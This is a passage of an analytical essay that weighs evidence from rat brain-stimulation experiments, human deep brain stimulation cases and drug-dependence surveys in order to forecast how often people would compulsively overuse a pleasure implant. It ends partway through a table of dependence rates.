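James Olds made the discovery partly by accident at McGill University in Montreal. He had aimed an electrode at an arousal network in a rat's brainstem and missed, according to Shizgal's *Brain Stimulation Reward*. He then put the rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it a quarter of a second of current, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). The rat kept going back to the place where it had last received the current. When the experimenters moved the stimulation to a different place, the rat searched there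 instead.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats send electric current into their own brains by pressing a lever. They disconnected the lever for some periods. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954)*, give figures for four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain. These rats spent 75% to 92% of the time responding when the lever worked and 6% to 21% when it didn't. The rats received no food or other reward for pressing, so the current itself must have been the reinforcement.

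*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives rates for many more sites. Without current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, they pressed at least 200 times an hour. Rates of about 5,000 an hour were common in the back of the hypothalamus, and the highest was 7,000.

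Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat that pressed 5,000 times in an hour received no more than about 42 minutes of stimulation. An implant that gave ten seconds per press could deliver the same amount with 250 presses, so a forecaster should compare the time spent under stimulation rather than the number of presses.

### Do rats press until they starve?

In one of Olds's tests, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward behaved differently. One with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but about 1,000 times in the whole day when it had the lever for 24 hours. The popular story is supposed to be about the rats of 1954, but the best known of those had electrodes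 in the septal area, where Olds later found that rats could get enough stimulation.

A later experiment supports the starvation story. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for stimulation, and this was their only chance to eat. Shizgal reports that when strong stimulation was available, rats worked for it instead of eating and starved themselves.

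Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, removed the time limit and let one rat press whenever it liked for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping before the experimenters ended the test. A rat can't live for 20 days without water, or work at that rate for so long without food, so this one must have kept eating and drinking to some extent. We can't tell from the pressing rate whether it lost weight.

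The average also leaves more free time than it seems to. Olds's fastest learners pressed once or twice a second. At one press a second, 42,000 presses take just under 12 hours, which would leave the other half of the day for eating and sleep. This was only one rat, and it may have pressed more slowly for longer, but even if it never stopped wanting the lever, that doesn't mean it did nothing else.

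Time pressure most likely explains the difference between the two experiments. In the first, the rat had only one mealtime, and every minute it spent pressing left a minute less for eating. In the second, a rat that skipped a meal at noon could eat at one. This distinction would also matter for a person with an implant, who can eat dinner two hours late but can't start a nine o'clock shift at eleven. If this comparison holds, overuse would harm a person's work and childcare before it harmed their nutrition.

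Hunger may also have made the stimulation more attractive. Olds found that hungry rats pressed faster for stimulation at some brain sites, and Gnazzo, Mourra and colleagues (2021) found that mice on restricted food learned more quickly to press a lever that stimulated their dopamine neurons. A feeding schedule that makes animals hungry enough to work for food could therefore also make the competing stimulation more rewarding.

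The more recent *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to have refuted the idea that this kind of stimulation overrides the need to eat. Rats received continuous current in the medial forebrain bundle for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight with the current still on. This is good evidence that the current doesn't permanently destroy appetite, and it is reassuring about an implant that runs in the background. But the experimenters controlled the current, so the experiment can't show what rats would do if they had to stop pressing a button in order to eat.

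There is also some evidence on whether animals would keep turning up the current, as Turchin and Denkenberger expect people to. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers. Both delivered a brief burst of current, but one made the next burst slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. By switching between them, each rat kept the current within a fairly narrow range, one for six hours and the other for four. This favours Taylor's view that users would settle at a comfortable level, but only over a few hours. The rats may have avoided stronger currents because these spread further and can reach areas where stimulation is unpleasant, so the result doesn't show that they enjoyed moderation.

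### How strong is the drive?

Olds measured the drive with a box that had a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. After three presses at one lever, the rat had to cross the grid to get three more at the other, and Olds increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation tolerated far more pain than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without it. Olds estimated that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. A day without food does a healthy rat little harm, though, so the test doesn't show that the rats would choose stimulation over survival.

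*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022), a review of research on the medial forebrain bundle, adds that rats will run uphill over hurdles to reach a lever, and that with continuous access they may press for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion. It also repeats an unpublished account from a colleague, Eliot Gardner, of macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered their stimulation. The experimenter couldn't pry it loose, and a mechanic at the air-force base eventually built a machine to pull it away, using a motor meant for retracting landing gear. The story should hardly change a forecast, because we don't know how many monkeys there were, how long the sessions lasted or how many monkeys let go easily.

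The same review describes limits on the drive for stimulation that popular accounts rarely mention. Shizgal's team had rats earn each burst by holding down a lever for a set total time. As the required time went up, the rats spent less of the session working and more of it resting, grooming or exploring.

It also depended on how recently they had been stimulated. In another experiment in the review, thirsty rats received free bursts of current and then entered a T-shaped maze with water down one arm and more stimulation down the other. They chose the stimulation if they entered at once or after a short delay, but chose the water after a long delay. Researchers call this the priming effect, and it fades quickly.

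Rats still remember the reward after the effect has faded. Olds had hungry rats run a maze with a stimulation pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth, although they had received no current since the previous session. So a rat with no competing reward hurries back to the pedal from memory, but a thirsty rat may need recent stimulation to choose the pedal over water. If people are similar, an hour's lock-out between sessions might reduce use by more than the time it blocks, because people would be more likely to choose something else once the effect had faded.

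### Mice that accept punishment

An electrode stimulates whatever lies near its tip, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of dopamine. Optogenetics can come much closer. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then make those neurons fire by shining light into the brain through a thin fibre.

Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva used this method in 2015 and 2018 to let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The mice learned to press eagerly. The researchers then added electric foot shocks, so a mouse had to accept some pain to keep getting the light. About 60% of the mice persisted and the rest largely gave up.

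The 2018 paper traced the difference to a connection between the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps animals evaluate the outcomes of their actions, and the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions and form habits. This connection had become stronger in the mice that persisted. When the researchers strengthened it in mice that had given up, those mice began pressing despite the shocks. Weakening it in the persistent mice had the opposite effect. Together, these results show that the stronger connection was a cause of the persistence.

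Laboratory mice of one strain have nearly identical genes and cages, yet they split into two groups. The title of the 2018 paper calls the underlying brain change "stochastic", meaning that chance plays a large part. If the same is true of people, a clinic could screen applicants for family history and personality and still be unable to tell who would lose control.

Cocaine seems to produce this persistence in fewer mice, and a 2021 study by Yue Li, Lüscher and colleagues offers an explanation. Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin, another chemical messenger, and serotonin weakens the same connection between the cortex and the striatum. Persistence was more common in mice whose serotonin system cocaine couldn't affect, and less common when the researchers raised serotonin in mice that were stimulating their dopamine neurons. Rates of cocaine addiction may therefore underestimate how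 often people would lose control of a device that acted on dopamine alone.

The 60% figure is not a sound forecast for people with implants. A mouse that accepts a brief shock may value the light more than it minds the pain, and still be able to stop. The share would presumably also change with the strength of the shock. An implant that used electric current would also not act on dopamine neurons alone. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that current in the medial forebrain bundle mainly excites other fibres, which conduct faster and respond more readily to brief pulses. In their model, signals from those fibres and from the dopamine neurons reach the systems that control behaviour by separate routes. Their evidence is that a drug that prolongs dopamine's action affected self-stimulation differently depending on whether rats worked for current or for light.

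### When there is something else to choose

Most of these animals had little to do except press a lever. When experimenters offer a good alternative, the results can be very different, although most studies that do this use drugs rather than direct brain stimulation.

In 2007, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose, on each trial, either an intravenous dose of cocaine or a drink sweetened with saccharin, but not both. Most of the rats (94%) preferred the sweet drink. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and it held even in rats whose cocaine intake had been escalating. Sugar worked as well as saccharin, so the result didn't depend on the sweetener being artificial.

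This is strong evidence that animals can take a drug eagerly without wanting it most. It applies less well to an implant, because injected cocaine takes some seconds to act, while electric current, like a sweet taste, acts immediately. But rats do not always prefer direct stimulation either. When choosing between brain stimulation and sugar pellets, they have preferred the sugar or shown no clear preference, depending on the frequency of the current and the size of the sugar reward.

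That seems to contradict the finding that rats starved beside a food lever. The priming effect may explain part of the difference. Choice experiments usually have pauses between trials, and a rat that picks sugar gets no current on that trial, so the effect of the last burst has time to fade. A rat with free use of a lever can press again within a second, and is always choosing just after its last burst. Current strength and electrode position probably matter too.

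Social contact, like sweetness, can compete with drugs. Marco Venniro and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats trained to take methamphetamine or heroin almost always chose time with another rat over the drug when each had its own lever. This held for males and females, at different doses, and for rats that scored high on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. But the rats chose the drug more often when the experimenters delayed the social reward or punished them for choosing it.

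A person with a full life has more alternatives than a rat in a box, but the best ones are often delayed in this way and take effort. Dinner with a friend may take a week to arrange and may turn out to be dull, whereas a button works at once.

Rat Park, the most famous experiment on this subject, is also the least reliable. People often cite it as proof that misery causes addiction. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada built a large enclosure where rats lived together with space and objects to explore. These rats drank much less morphine solution than rats living alone in cages. Later attempts to reproduce the difference failed, including one that Bruce Petrie published in 1996. Venniro's experiments better support the more modest claim that company can compete with a drug, because the same rats chose directly between the two.

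### From rats to people

The basic circuitry transfers fairly well from rats to people, since both have dopamine neurons and the regions they connect to. The exact target transfers less well because, as Pallikaras and Shizgal note, researchers still disagree about the structure of the human equivalent of the medial forebrain bundle. Even for rats, a forecast about "an electrode in the reward system" is too vague. Olds's maps show that moving an electrode by half a millimetre could change whether a rat's pressing depended on its hunger. In one castrated rat with an electrode in a different region, the caudate nucleus, pressing depended entirely on testosterone. The rat responded well to a weak current after hormone injections, but without them it ignored a current more than three times as strong.

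The power of direct stimulation should also transfer to humans, because it comes from bypassing the body. Shizgal reports that nutrients building up in the gut reduce the reward from sugar more than the reward from current. A person's gut could likewise do little to limit the reward from an implant. Individual variation probably transfers too. If nearly identical mice in nearly identical cages react differently to the same stimulation, it is very unlikely that every user would lose control or that none would.

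People can foresee consequences that the animals could not. No rat in the starvation experiment could know on the first day what pressing would do to it by the tenth, but a person can read about what happened to the first hundred owners. People can also ask for a daily limit, and they live among others who notice when they miss work. Social influence won't always reduce use, since friends can make a device fashionable and a company can advertise it, but a rat alone in a box has nobody to encourage or discourage it.

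Because of these differences, constant pressing in a bare box is only weak evidence that people would use stimulation heavily at home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressing for most of the day is 0.95 if most human users would lose control and 0.80 if few would. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise a forecast of 20% to about 23%. If rats living in groups, with food always available and plenty to explore, pressed just as much for months, the ratio should be much larger, because boredom, isolation and short mealtimes could no longer explain the pressing.

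## Examine the people who have had electrodes in reward areas

Unlike the rats Olds studied, patients with implanted electrodes can describe how the stimulation feels. But all of them were ill, and very few could trigger or adjust the current themselves, so most of their cases don't show what people would do with direct control.

### Heath's patients at Tulane

Doctors at Tulane University in New Orleans, led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, began stimulating patients' brains in 1950. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports a total of about 100 patients over three decades. The doctors first used stimulation to treat schizophrenia and later many other conditions.

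Heath's favourite target was what he called the septal region. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, he used the name for a wide area at the base of the forebrain that included the septal nuclei and part of the ventral striatum, where the nucleus accumbens lies. A "septal" electrode in one of his patients may therefore have been in a different structure from a septal electrode in a rat.

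Heath gave only a handful of these patients a button for stimulating themselves, according to Kringelbach and Berridge's *Scientific American* article *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. He described two of them in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). According to its abstract, patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

One of the two was probably the man with narcolepsy described in *Physical Control of the Mind*, by José Delgado, another brain-implant researcher. The man had a small stimulator that could reach several points in his brain, and a counter recorded his choices for 17 weeks. He used the septal button most. He said it felt "good", but it never brought him to orgasm and it left him impatient. Delgado also reports that septal stimulation made patients with schizophrenia more alert, so the man may also have pressed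 the button to stay awake. The counter would have recorded those presses in the same way as presses for pleasure.

The most famous patient is known as B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes him as a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of depression and drug use, who was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. In 1970, Heath put electrodes in several regions of his brain, including the septal region, and let him stimulate himself with a button for limited periods. Heath also hoped the stimulation would make him heterosexual.

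Accounts disagree about how often B-19 pressed. Kringelbach and Berridge give 1,500 presses in a single three-hour session, while Gizmodo gives 850 in the same time. Heath's 1972 paper, *Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man*, reports 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses in three separate three-hour sessions. The highest rate was therefore about 500 an hour, or one press every seven seconds. That is well above the 200 an hour that marked a rewarding site in Olds's rats, but only a tenth of the rate common in rats with electrodes in the back of the hypothalamus.

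B-19 protested each time the staff took the unit away, which is good evidence that he wanted to continue at that moment but weak evidence about what he would have done with a button of his own. Olds's septal rat slowed down greatly once it had the lever all day. B-19 had only short sessions, so nobody found out whether he would have slowed down too.

*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that B-19 felt pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. Heath wrote that B-19 began to take an interest in the female staff. Heath then paid a woman to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while the electrodes were connected. Heath later claimed that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a more recent review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

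### What is wrong with the Tulane evidence

The ethical problems are severe. Many of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. In another experiment from 1963, Heath's group gave a lever and a button to a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, then kept changing which electrode each control activated. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, classify this experiment as mind control. They note that the published report calls the man "clearly nonnormal" and never states that he consented or knew the experiment's purpose.

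The New York Review of Books reports that two patients in Heath's programme died of brain abscesses and that others had seizures and infections. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that his patients with schizophrenia felt pleasure during septal stimulation but got little lasting therapeutic benefit. Heath also tested a supposed brainwashing drug for the CIA, including on a prisoner, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*.

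Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, argues in History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?* that critics judge him by the standards of a later time. This is partly fair, since American psychiatry still officially classed homosexuality as a disorder when Heath treated B-19. But it doesn't make the results more reliable. A man in custody, whose comfort and perhaps release depended on his doctor, had as much reason in 1970 as he would now to report whatever the doctor seemed to hope for.

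The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who later worked with Berridge on rats, accused Heath of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". The New York Review of Books also raises doubts about whether the electrodes were where Heath thought they were. If they weren't, B-19's behaviour is still evidence, but about some unknown part of his brain.

These faults weaken some claims more than others. The claim that B-19 "became heterosexual" depended heavily on Heath's interpretation, and the claim that he felt pleasure depended on what he chose to tell Heath. A count of presses depends less on interpretation or self-report, so it seems safe to conclude that at least one man pressed hundreds of times an hour and objected when he had to stop.

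### The woman with the pain implant

The strongest case of loss of control comes from outside Heath's work. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays touch and other sensations from the body. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the strength of the stimulation herself with a dial.

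Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes the central passage of the report. The effect was strongest when she left the stimulator on at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used on the dial, and she continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over the last two years, she also had frequent anxiety attacks, periods of compulsive water drinking and stretches of almost complete inactivity.

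She meets both parts of this report's definition of loss of control, since she continued despite serious harm and asked her family to limit her access. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities got worse, although her visual and spatial abilities improved.

*The Erotic Button*, a blog post about the case, gives more of her history, but it puts the electrode on the wrong side of her brain, so its other details need some caution. It reports that she had abused alcohol and that an earlier electrode, implanted in about 1979, relieved her pain for six months and then stopped working. The second electrode also relieved the pain for only a few months.

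If that history is right, it counts against the assumption, shared by Taylor and by Turchin and Denkenberger, that electrical stimulation causes no tolerance. Her pain may instead have got worse, which would look the same as tolerance. But the pain relief faded twice, while she went on seeking the erotic effect for years. Tolerance may develop to one effect of an electrode and not to another, so a forecaster can't assume that all of a device's effects will wear off or that none will.

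Taylor set this woman's case aside because she had a history of addiction and her device was for pain. Her history does make her a poor guide to people who have never had such problems, but a forecast about the whole population has to include people who have had a drinking problem, since they could also buy a device on general sale. Her device is a better reason for caution, because the electrode was in a thalamic nucleus that is not a standard part of the reward circuitry, and the implant was not designed to give pleasure. Her case is therefore an uncertain guide to an implant in the nucleus accumbens, which might be easier to resist or much harder.

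Doctors now commonly treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen region. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus, a usual target for this treatment. He discovered that switching the device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of doing it. He seems to have enjoyed the change in current more than the current itself, since leaving the stimulator on would have been easier. The account describes continued use but no neglect, harm or other sign that he lost control.

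### Asking a doctor for more happiness

Other patients have had no button but have asked their doctors for a particular setting. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and the treatment had worked fairly well. When the man needed a new battery, the Tübingen neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate how he felt out of 10. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from Frank's book published in Nautilus, gives the results.

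| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, he broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the ecstasy felt almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, where his happiness and anxiety were both about normal. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" for the next few weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that constant rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for ordinary changes in mood. The patient gave in, but he later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him. Frank suggests he may have found a more willing doctor.

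This case gives some support to both forecasts. The man disliked 5 volts, which supports Taylor's view that people would not turn a device up indefinitely, although his anxiety also returned at that setting and gave him a reason to turn it down. But he was not content with feeling normal either, and he asked for more after a single night at 3 volts. If he had controlled the voltage, he might have moved it to 3.5 and gone back to work, or he might have wanted 4 volts a week later and 5 by the spring. Letting him control it would have shown which, but Synofzik had good medical reasons not to do that.

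Happiness is also hard to separate from relief in his ratings. His anxiety, which he rated 8 at the lowest setting, was gone at 4 volts. A healthy person with an anxiety of 1 could get much less relief.

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The first settings on her device made her suddenly very happy but did nothing for her compulsions. She asked Denys to leave them as they were because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to treat her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

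She asked to keep the current she had and did not ask for more. This is evidence that she endorsed the stimulation, but she asked while the current was on, so her request may have been partly an effect of it. Asking her again a month after Denys switched it off would have been more informative. If she had still wanted it back, it would be hard to explain her request as only an effect of active stimulation, though craving could still have played a part.

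### Most patients report nothing of the kind

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered DBS for depression, told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system would produce "people who demand more and more current". She instead stimulates an area of the cortex that is overactive in depression. Her first patient felt a sudden calm when the current came on, and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The lasting improvement came over months and involved no euphoria. Another patient, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that the stimulation would not have that effect.

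Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist at the University of Bonn, stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, where rats will work for a weaker current than they will elsewhere in the brain. If Mayberg were right, Schlaepfer's patients should be among the first to show it. He told Nautilus that his group had never seen hypomania in them, and that the worst reaction to too much current was a tingling feeling, like the effect of too much coffee.

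Schlaepfer was defending his own treatment against a rival's criticism and gave no figures in the interview, but hypomania would be hard for a psychiatrist to miss. If his description is accurate, current in this bundle does not automatically make people euphoric. That doesn't show that the same patients would use a button sparingly, because their doctors chose the settings to treat depression and left the current running. The patients had nothing to press and no particular action for the current to reinforce.

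Euphoria is more common with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) report in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* that about 4% to 15% of Parkinson's patients with these electrodes develop abnormally elevated mood. They describe a 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history before his illness. When a doctor activated a lower contact on the left electrode, the man laughed uncontrollably, kicked and walked backwards. After he went home, he behaved impulsively and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. He said he was "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". Returning to the earlier settings stopped this behavior.

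The patient did not ask for the elation back, and the researchers cut their tests short because he was in significant distress. Some of the people who felt euphoric with a wireheading device might also find it distressing and dislike it. His electrodes were there to control movement, though, and his behaviour may have come as much from lost inhibition as from pleasure.

Stimulation can also reduce wanting. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for an anxiety disorder. His anxiety did not improve, but his alcohol dependence improved considerably.

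The largest set of human results comes from epilepsy surgery. Surgeons place fine electrodes in the brain to find where seizures begin, then pass current through them and ask what the patient feels. In *The origin of pleasant sensations*, Villard, Dary and colleagues reviewed 10,106 such stimulations in 329 patients. Thirteen stimulations, in nine patients, produced a pleasant sensation. Pleasant sensations made up 0.60% of all responses, and unpleasant emotions made up 5.13%.

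The percentages are easy to misread because they exclude stimulations that produced no response. They imply that only about 2,165 of the 10,106 stimulations had an effect that the researchers counted. The thirteen pleasant ones are about 0.13% of all stimulations. Of the patients, 2.7% felt something pleasant at least once.

Electrical stimulation of the brain usually isn't pleasant. But surgeons choose the sites to find where seizures start, and they rarely sample the basal forebrain, which includes Heath's septal region. Most of the pleasant responses came from the amygdala and the front of the insula, a fold of cortex, but there may be other pleasant sites that surgeons rarely test. The study gives a fair estimate of how often stimulation feels good when the electrode was placed for other reasons. A company building a pleasure implant would look for pleasant sites and might find them much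 more often.

### Did the electrodes produce pleasure or only wanting?

Kringelbach and Berridge think Heath misunderstood his own results. In their Scientific American article, they argue that B-19's electrodes made him want more stimulation without giving him much pleasure. They point out that he never exclaimed "Oh, that feels nice!" and report that their literature reviews turned up no patient who found the classic electrodes expressly pleasurable. The current gave at least one patient a strong desire to drink and others, including B-19, an urge for sex. Researchers at the time took the sexual urges as a sign of pleasure, but an urge is a form of wanting.

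Heath's 1963 abstract fits this reading because it describes patients who pressed for reasons other than pleasure. The sexual cases fit it too. Heath reported sexual arousal in 54 patients during septal stimulation, but the current never produced an orgasm. The man with narcolepsy never reached one with his septal button, and neither did Portenoy's patient with her bursts at full strength. Arousal that keeps building without reaching orgasm would give someone a reason to press again, even if no single press felt especially good.

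According to *The Erotic Button*, Portenoy's patient called the experience "pleasant discomfort". Berridge told the blog's author that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description. Yet she badly wanted to repeat the experience. He and David Nguyen have produced a similar mismatch between wanting and liking in rats by stimulating their brains whenever they came close to an electrified rod. Some of the rats kept touching the rod despite the shocks. Once the stimulation stopped, the rats buried it, as rats normally do with something that has hurt them. Robinson and Berridge report that some Parkinson's patients crave their dopamine medication without liking it any more than other patients do.

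The evidence that B-19 felt pleasure is better than Kringelbach and Berridge allow. They quote Heath's statement that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", and Moan and Heath write that he described euphoria and that they observed it. A forecaster could reasonably distrust this testimony, because Heath expected pleasure, B-19 depended on him, and B-19 could have mistaken a surge of wanting for pleasure. But the forecaster should then record it as doubtful evidence of pleasure rather than disregard it.

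Reports from other teams are harder to discount:

- *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder and electrodes near the nucleus accumbens. When surgeons stimulated one side, she smiled with the opposite half of her face and became euphoric, and both effects ended with the current. A half smile could be partly a muscle reaction, but that doesn't explain the euphoria.
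- Delgado and his collaborators stimulated the caudate nucleus of a reserved man with epilepsy. He talked more than twice as much, joked and sang loudly, and the good mood lasted about ten minutes. It happened in three separate sessions and never when they tested other areas.
- Synofzik's patient rated his happiness at 10 out of 10.
- Kringelbach and Berridge describe an amputee of their own, whose electrode in the brainstem relieved his pain and gave him deep feelings of pleasure. Scans showed a burst of activity in a part of the orbitofrontal cortex that tracks how pleasant people find things.

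The amputee's case doesn't contradict their view of Heath's patients, because his electrode was somewhere else. None of these four people had a button, so their cases show that stimulation can feel good, but not that people would press a button to get it. The people who did press, such as B-19 and Portenoy's patient, gave more ambiguous accounts of how it felt.

The most plausible explanation is that different electrodes did different things, and that some raised both wanting and liking. Coutinho and colleagues' patient felt ecstatic during one test, but after an earlier episode he said he had acted partly against his own wishes. To learn more, researchers would need to measure wanting and liking separately in the same patient. Until they do, B-19's case is weak evidence that people overuse a device because they enjoy it, and somewhat better evidence that they might press it often whether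 or not they enjoy it.

### Is it only depressed people who press constantly?

Taylor's forecast relies on Heath's remark that people do not stimulate themselves constantly while feeling good, and that only depressed people would. The remark fits how Heath saw the treatment. In HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, he claims that stimulating the pleasure system stopped rage attacks in violent patients and pain in people with cancer or arthritis. If stimulation mainly relieves suffering, people who aren't suffering have little reason to use it.

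B-19 fits the remark, since he had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression. Portenoy's patient fits less well, because the published accounts emphasise pain and later anxiety rather than depression. Both fit a looser version, in which constant users are people who feel bad for any reason.

The looser version would fit the patients whether or not it was true, because doctors put electrodes only in people with serious illnesses, so nearly everyone who could have become a heavy user already felt bad. To test the remark, researchers would have to compare ill people with happy people who had the same device. Ultrasound studies in healthy volunteers are only a first step towards that.

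A second test is to follow the same person as their mood changes. If people stop pressing once they feel good, B-19 should have lost interest when he became euphoric, but he protested when the staff disconnected him. Synofzik's patient said he felt fine and asked for more anyway. Both cases count against the remark as Taylor uses it.

A defender of Heath could reply that B-19 knew the good mood would not last. Kringelbach and Berridge report that the symptoms of Heath's patients came back when the stimulation stopped. Perhaps B-19 was trying to avoid returning to his usual misery, and someone whose usual mood was good would have handed the unit back. This is a sensible hypothesis, but it would make Heath's remark about a person's mood without the device, and Taylor could no longer argue that a device protects people from overuse by making them feel good.

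Heath knew his patients far better than anyone reading about them now, so the remark deserves some weight as a clinical impression. But he had given buttons to only a handful of people, so the remark should not change a forecast about healthy users by more than a few percentage points.

### Why the published cases mislead in both directions

Medical journals publish case reports because something unusual happened. Doctors don't write up a pain patient who turned the dial to a comfortable level and left it there. Compulsive use is therefore more common in the literature than among patients, and retelling adds to this bias. B-19 appears in popular articles, blog posts and books on happiness, but very few people have heard of the man with narcolepsy, who had a button for 17 weeks, far longer than B-19's sessions lasted.

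The way doctors treat these patients also makes compulsive use look rarer than it might be with a wireheading device. Doctors usually aim for a site that treats a disease, limit the strength and keep control of the settings. They treat elation as a side effect and change the current to reduce it. Coutinho and colleagues did this with their patient, Denys did it with his, and Synofzik kept his patient's happiness below the level the patient asked for. Such decisions may well protect patients, but they also exclude the cases most likely to show what happens when someone gets a pleasurable setting and keeps it. And if a doctor notices a patient overusing a dial and lowers the maximum, the case may never be published.

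These two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A forecaster needs to know how many patients have had free control of an electrode that felt good, and how many of them lost control. Suppose Portenoy's patient is the only one who did. To use invented numbers, the rate is 2.5% if 40 people have had such control, and 25% if only four have. The published cases are compatible with either figure.

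The same problem affects the reassuring evidence. That almost none of the thousands of people who have had DBS became addicted to it tells us little about whether wireheading is fairly safe. Patients whose doctors set the current have no free pleasure button, so they would show hardly any compulsive use whether most people or only a few would lose control of one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

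Before 1986, someone could reasonably have doubted that a person would neglect her family and injure her own finger to keep using an electrode. Portenoy's patient did both, so it is now very hard to argue that no one would. Her case should barely change an estimate of how many people would do the same, because doctors would probably have published a case like hers whether it was one in four or one in a thousand.

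## Use drug use and other existing ways of changing one's own reward

Unlike the electrode cases, drug use can provide a rate of overuse, because surveys reach people who tried a drug and lost interest as well as people who developed a problem. There are also far more drug users than electrode cases. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* (Smith and Grisel, 2026) reports that about 296 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2021, and that an estimated 39.5 million had a drug use disorder, which is about 13% of those users.

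### Count everyone who tried the drug

In *Factors Associated With Cocaine Use Disorder*, a French study covering 2019 to 2023, 5,106 of 6,863 cocaine users (74%) had a use disorder. The data came from a monitoring programme that recruits mostly through addiction services, which rarely see people who tried cocaine and lost interest.

This kind of selection can make a modest risk look very high. Suppose 21 of every 100 people who try cocaine become dependent, and a third of those 21 go to a clinic, along with 3% of the other 79. The clinic then gets about seven dependent users and two others for every 100 people who try the drug, so about three quarters of its cocaine patients are dependent. A doctor there could describe every patient accurately but wrongly conclude that most people who try cocaine become dependent.

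Relapse figures have the same problem. Yuen, Kouzani and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders*, cite estimates that 75% to 98% of people relapse within a year of addiction treatment. These estimates leave out people who stop without treatment. Household surveys err in the other direction, because they tend to miss people who are in prison or living on the streets, and they exclude anyone who has died of an overdose.

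### How many users become dependent?

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) used a national American survey from the early 2000s to estimate what share of each drug's users ever become dependent on it. Drug Policy Facts, an online collection of drug research, quotes the results. The newest comparable study of several drugs, *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2018), uses a 2007 survey of 8,841 Australian adults. It counts any use disorder, including cases too mild to qualify as dependence.

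| Drug | Dependent within ten years (US) | Ever dependent (US) | Ever had a use disorder (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
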